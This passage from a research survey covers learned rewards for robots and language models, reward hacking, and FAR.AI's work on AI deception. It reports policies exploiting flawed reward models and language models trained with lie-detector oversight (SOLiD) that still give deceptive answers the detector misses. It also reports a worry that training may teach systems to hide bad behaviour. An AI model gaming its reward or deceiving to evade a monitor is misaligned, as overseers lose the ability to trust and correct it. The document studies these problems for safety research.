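The two RoboReward models are versions of Qwen3-VL that the team trained on about 45,000 scored examples. Most robot recordings show successes, so the team created failures by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not carried out and by cutting videos short. Without these artificial failures, the error of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5, and a small model with specialised training beat much larger ones. No model was best on every part of the benchmark, and RoboReward 8B came eighth on one of the robot datasets.

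Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with different sources of reward. The success rates come from 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policies trained with it. This is more encouraging than the jump in the kneeling test, and suggests that checking reward models before training policies with them is useful for comparing similar ones.

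Whether specialised training helps in general is less clear. The RoboReward models had an advantage on this benchmark because their training examples came from the same collections of recordings, although with different tasks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based detectors of failed robot attempts. Those trained specifically for this task mostly did worse than general-purpose VLMs and than the same models before that training. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks in which success depends on whether parts are touching.

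Training data can still make a large difference. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on more than a million recordings, including many failures. It learned to estimate progress and to pick the better of two attempts. In their robot-learning experiments, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

### Getting more out of an existing model

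Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, found that the way researchers extract a reward can matter more than the size of the model. An earlier method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), has the VLM write down a percentage of completion for each frame, which many open models do badly. TOPReward instead shows the model the video so far, with a statement that the robot completes the task, and uses the log-probability that the model's next word is "True":

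r_t = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction).

The main test measured how closely the order of the scores followed the order of the frames in recordings of successful attempts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Method and model | ManiRewardBench | Open X-Embodiment |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.316 | 0.218 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.864 | 0.890 |
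| Robometer 4B, trained for rewards | 0.858 | 0.838 |

With the same 8-billion-parameter model, the new method roughly tripled or quadrupled the score. A 32-billion-parameter model did worse on one collection and slightly better on the other. A simple timer would also get a perfect score on this test, so the team checked whether the instruction mattered. Replacing it with the instruction for another task lowered the average log-probability from −1.68 to −5.04. The 32-billion-parameter model was also better at telling successes from failures.

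These results partly restore the case for the original idea, since TOPReward needs no reward training and takes a short instruction. But the team used the scores only to weight human demonstrations for imitation, which improved results on all six real-robot tasks. The team did not test training a policy by trial and error to maximise the scores. The method is also sensitive to the format of the prompt, and worked less well than GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

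### Different words for the same goal

If a sentence is to replace a reward function, its paraphrases should give the same reward. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. They counted how often a model rated the same recording as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another. When the paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the final state, this happened for 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9% with RoboReward 4B and 11% with RoboReward 8B.

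Larger models were not reliably steadier. In the Gemma 3 family, the rate rose from 21% at 12 billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion. In Qwen3-VL, it fell from 26% at 8 billion to 19% at 32 billion, then returned to 26% at 235 billion. Reasoning before answering helped some models and hurt others. These results are evidence against expecting size alone to solve the problem, though newer models may well do better.

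The contradictions also affected which behaviour a model selected. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, 0.97 levels. When each picked the best of 20 attempts, Claude's choices averaged a true score of 3.98 out of 5. Gemini's averaged 3.22, barely better than the 3.16 from choosing at random. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduced the problem, as did training a model to give all the paraphrases the same score.

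### Rewards for tasks that are not finished

Errors do the most damage when the model rewards a failure. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on three games with rewards based on CLIP-style similarity. In all three, these agents did worse than agents without any VLM reward. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they were rewarded even for falling off cliffs. The similarity scores often ignored the order of steps and stayed high when only part of a task was complete. The researchers also added errors to an otherwise perfect reward, and found that giving small rewards in the wrong places hurt learning more than leaving out correct rewards. They acknowledged that their tasks, which were long and gave few other rewards, may exaggerate the effect.

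Newer VLMs still make this kind of error. Navasardyan and colleagues found a bias towards predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous. GPT-5 did not show this bias in *OSCAR* (2026), a study of AI-generated robot videos. It correctly rejected 90% of failures but missed about a third of the successes.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) showed how such errors can ruin training. The team used Qwen3-VL 8B with a general task instruction to reward a simulated robot for fitting a nut onto a peg. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. Their method, Demo2Reward, has a second VLM rewrite the instruction repeatedly and keeps the versions that best match a few human demonstrations. On a task of moving a can, this cut the share of unfinished moments that the model counted as successes from 26.1% to zero, but also cut the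 share of real successes it recognised from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, but policies trained with the new instructions also did better, including on a real robot.

The improved instructions describe what the objects look like, where they should end up, which signs indicate failure and which small deviations to ignore. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the model perceived the scene. A person would be unlikely to write such an instruction without first seeing the model's mistakes.

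## What if the trained system exploits the learned reward?

A policy can exploit mistakes in a learned reward, as seems to have happened with the smaller versions of CLIP. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI argued that this problem affects most methods for aligning AI systems. Critics answered that people can correct a reward model during training. That only works if people notice the mistakes, and FAR.AI's recent work on language models deals with raters who miss them.

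### Main systems and their helpers

In the post, Gleave distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helpers, other models that developers use to train or check it. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model. When a helper provides the training signal, training rewards the main system for finding behaviour that the helper scores too highly. The main system doesn't have to intend to cheat, since even a simple optimisation process can find such errors.

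Gleave rated several types of method by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper, and called the ratings subjective. These are two of them:

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |

Imitation learning is less risky because it only trains the system to match demonstrations. The nearest equivalent to reward hacking is copying the demonstrations too closely, which is fairly harmless. However, imitation keeps performance near the human level, which is why Skalse worked on rewards. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too complex for people to judge alone, got the same ratings as RL on a learned reward model.

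The claim that helpers will have exploitable errors rests on research into adversarial attacks. Image classifiers were still vulnerable almost ten years after researchers first described the problem in 2013. FAR.AI's own attack won 97% of games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A later version of the attack won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions. Reward models for language models also gave high scores to gibberish, so developers had to add a KL penalty, which penalises the trained model when its output probabilities move too far from those of the model it started as.

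Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. Some defences have improved since then. In July 2026, according to FAR.AI's *News* page, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. But those tests concerned attempts to misuse a finished model, and didn't measure how well a reward model would withstand a long training run.

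### More robust helpers, or methods that tolerate flaws

One remedy is to make the helpers more robust. Gleave thought this worthwhile, but noted that many researchers had already worked on it and made only modest progress. The post favours the other remedy, fault-tolerant alignment, which uses methods that still work when the helpers have flaws.

Developers could, for example, start from a system trained by imitation and limit how much they optimise it further, as RLHF does with its KL penalty. They could also use the reward model only to pick the best of several answers, as in the summarisation study. This performs about as well as RL and changes the system less, but takes too much compute when there are many answers. Another proposal is to return the main system to an earlier saved version from time to time and retrain it with the newest reward model. The reward model then only has to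 avoid repeatedly rewarding the same exploit. If the retrained system behaves differently from the previous one, the difference may also reveal an exploit.

Some errors in a learned reward are tolerable. Gleave imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for crashing and, by mistake, 3 for circling the block when the road signs have certain stickers on them. An attacker could use the stickers to make the car waste time, but the reward model would still penalise crashes. A helper may therefore be good enough if it never approves a catastrophic action, even if it makes other mistakes.

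### Can people correct the reward during training?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised the main objections on LessWrong. In ordinary RLHF, developers can keep collecting human judgements during training. If the policy finds an exploit, human raters mark down the results, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about the behaviour the current policy produces. Its errors increase the number of human judgements training needs, but Greenblatt expected larger models to need fewer. He also doubted that these failures were dangerous, because they should appear early and companies would have commercial reasons to fix them.

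Gleave came to agree with much of this. If people recognise each exploit, the worst likely outcome is a policy that keeps moving from one exploit to another, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. The two still disagreed about how many human judgements this would take. Gleave thought the number might grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits individually. Human correction also fails when the work is too complex for people to judge. Gleave was also unsure whether later training would remove bad behaviour that an earlier reward had encouraged, or only teach the system to hide it.

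Greenblatt's other objection was that direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. DPO adjusts the language model directly, making answers people preferred more probable relative to those they rejected. Greenblatt thought this should remove the problem for ordinary RLHF, though not for schemes in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems. Gleave replied that DPO derives from the same mathematical objective as RLHF, so reward hacking had probably become implicit rather than disappeared, though Gleave was not confident about this.

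Where people can judge the results, these objections reduce the dispute mostly to how many judgements training needs. The argument is stronger where a bad answer looks good to the raters, which Greenblatt treated as a separate problem. DPO doesn't help there either, because it learns from the same mistaken preferences.

### Sending suspicious answers to a better reviewer

Suppose an activist asks an AI assistant how preparations for a protest against a company are going. The assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company. A truthful answer assesses the plans and mentions the leak, while a deceptive one praises the plans and omits the leak. A rater who doesn't know about the leak may prefer the deceptive answer, and the reward model will then learn to favour answers like it.

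The example comes from DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used it to test SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), which sends answers to expensive reviewers only when a lie detector flags them as suspicious. Chris Cundy and Gleave introduced the method in 2025 and found that whether training made models honest depended on the detector's accuracy and the training settings.

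SOLiD works in four steps:

1. Developers train a lie detector on a small set of answers already labelled truthful or deceptive. In these experiments it was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).
2. The detector scores each answer in the preference data and flags those above a threshold.
3. Flagged answers go to an expensive, reliable reviewer. The rest go to a cheap reviewer, whom a plausible lie can fool.
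4. The reviewers' scores determine which answer in each pair counts as preferred, and RLHF then proceeds as usual.

The team simulated both reviewers with fixed scores. A truthful answer gets 1 point. A deceptive answer gets 2 if it escapes the detector and −1 if the detector flags it. With R_t and R_d as the scores of the truthful and the deceptive answer, the probability that the truthful one counts as preferred is

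P = exp(R_t) / (exp(R_t) + exp(R_d)).

A lie therefore wins about 73% of comparisons if it escapes the detector and 12% if it doesn't. With a detector that catches 60% of lies, lies win about 36% of all comparisons. Training can still reward lying, though, because the reward model may learn to recognise the lies that escape and score them above honest answers. The more reward models did this, the more undetected deceptive answers the language models trained on them gave, with correlations for individual models ranging from 0.52 to 0.94.

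### Larger models gave fewer undetected lies

The main measure was undetected deception, the share of a trained model's answers to new questions that were deceptive and that the detector didn't flag. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive. With a detector that caught 99% of deceptive answers in the training data, undetected deception was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion.

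The detector's 99% success rate is for answers written before training. After training, even the largest model gave undetected deceptive answers about 14% of the time. The final test also used one fixed threshold for every run, whatever threshold the team had used to label the data.

The downward trend was robust for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and Qwen models showed it at detection rates of 90% and 99%. The evidence was weaker at lower rates, and the team ran few experiments with the 405-billion-parameter model.

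Larger reward models were not harder to exploit. When the detector caught at most 80% of lies, they learned the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies more strongly than smaller ones did. But larger language models were less deceptive before RL began, and limiting how far RL could change them helped keep them that way. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preferences mattered about equally in most of their experiments.

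The team also looked for reward hacking in the style of the answers. The Llama models showed only mild signs, such as ending answers with stock questions. The smallest Qwen model began nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately". Many of these answers were truthful, so the model had apparently learned an opening that earned a high reward regardless of what followed.

### False alarms and other limits

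Developers may have no examples of lies for the task they care about, and have to train the detector on other data. In their blog post on the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give the share of honest DolusChat answers that different detectors wrongly flagged when set to catch 90% of lies:

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK (statements under pressure to deceive) | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
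| TrueFalseFacts (simple factual statements) | 14% | Not reported |

The detectors trained on other data kept undetected deception about as low as the DolusChat detector did. But every false alarm sends an honest answer to the expensive reviewer, so at the Qwen rates most of the savings disappear. Detectors also did badly when their training answers came from a different source than the answers they checked. When set to catch most lies, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the truthful answers that an 8-billion-parameter model had written itself.

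A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged answer −1 point, so developers need no expensive reviewer after training the detector. It led to about as much undetected deception as the full method, roughly 10% to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. The team warns in the post that this depends on a low rate of false alarms. Yet in the paper, the variant did no worse when the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of honest answers. That comparison covers only deception, and the team did not test how the training affected the models' other abilities.

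The experiments were also simpler than real training. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, whereas real preference data mixes all kinds of pairs. The lies were always identifiable from the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could spot them, and the team expects such a monitor to do better than a probe on this data. The study left out models that reason at length before answering.

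Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of training. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from checking the answer, for example by running a program's unit tests. This avoids learning a reward from raters, but a model can still pass the tests without solving the task. The team calls extending SOLiD to RLVR a natural next step.

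### FAR.AI's agenda since 2024

Only a small part of FAR.AI's recent output concerns learning rewards. Leaving out events and announcements, its *News* page lists 16 research posts from 2025 and 2026:

| Main subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking systems to find weaknesses), security or evaluation | 10 |
| Deception | 4 |
| Persuasion as a threat to human control | 1 |
| Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data | 1 |

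Two of the four posts on deception, both about SOLiD, deal with learning from preferences. None of the 16 posts is about distances between reward functions or rewards from vision-language models. The change was already visible in 2024, when FAR.AI posted about the robustness of Go programs and language models, planning in neural networks, and language models' choices in moral dilemmas.

FAR.AI's *Research* page now lists two agendas, AI Security & Red-Teaming and Deception. The 2023 value alignment category is gone, but part of its subject is now covered under Deception, where one aim is to use signs of deceptive behaviour to train models to be more honest. The page also features a study of deception detectors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

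FAR.AI has given reasons for taking up work on security and deception. Its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* cites the use of language models in terrorist planning and state-sponsored cyberattacks during 2025, along with a rise in misaligned behaviour as AI agents came into wide use. In *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, FAR.AI describes the sequence it wants to prevent, in which a model becomes misaligned, deceives its evaluators and causes harm after release. These reasons don't explain why FAR.AI left its earlier work on reward functions.

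FAR.AI's deception team wrote in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that lie detectors might help produce aligned systems as well as monitor them, if they withstand the pressure of training. A detector used this way is another helper in Gleave's sense. In March 2026, the team thought the research had not yet reached that point.
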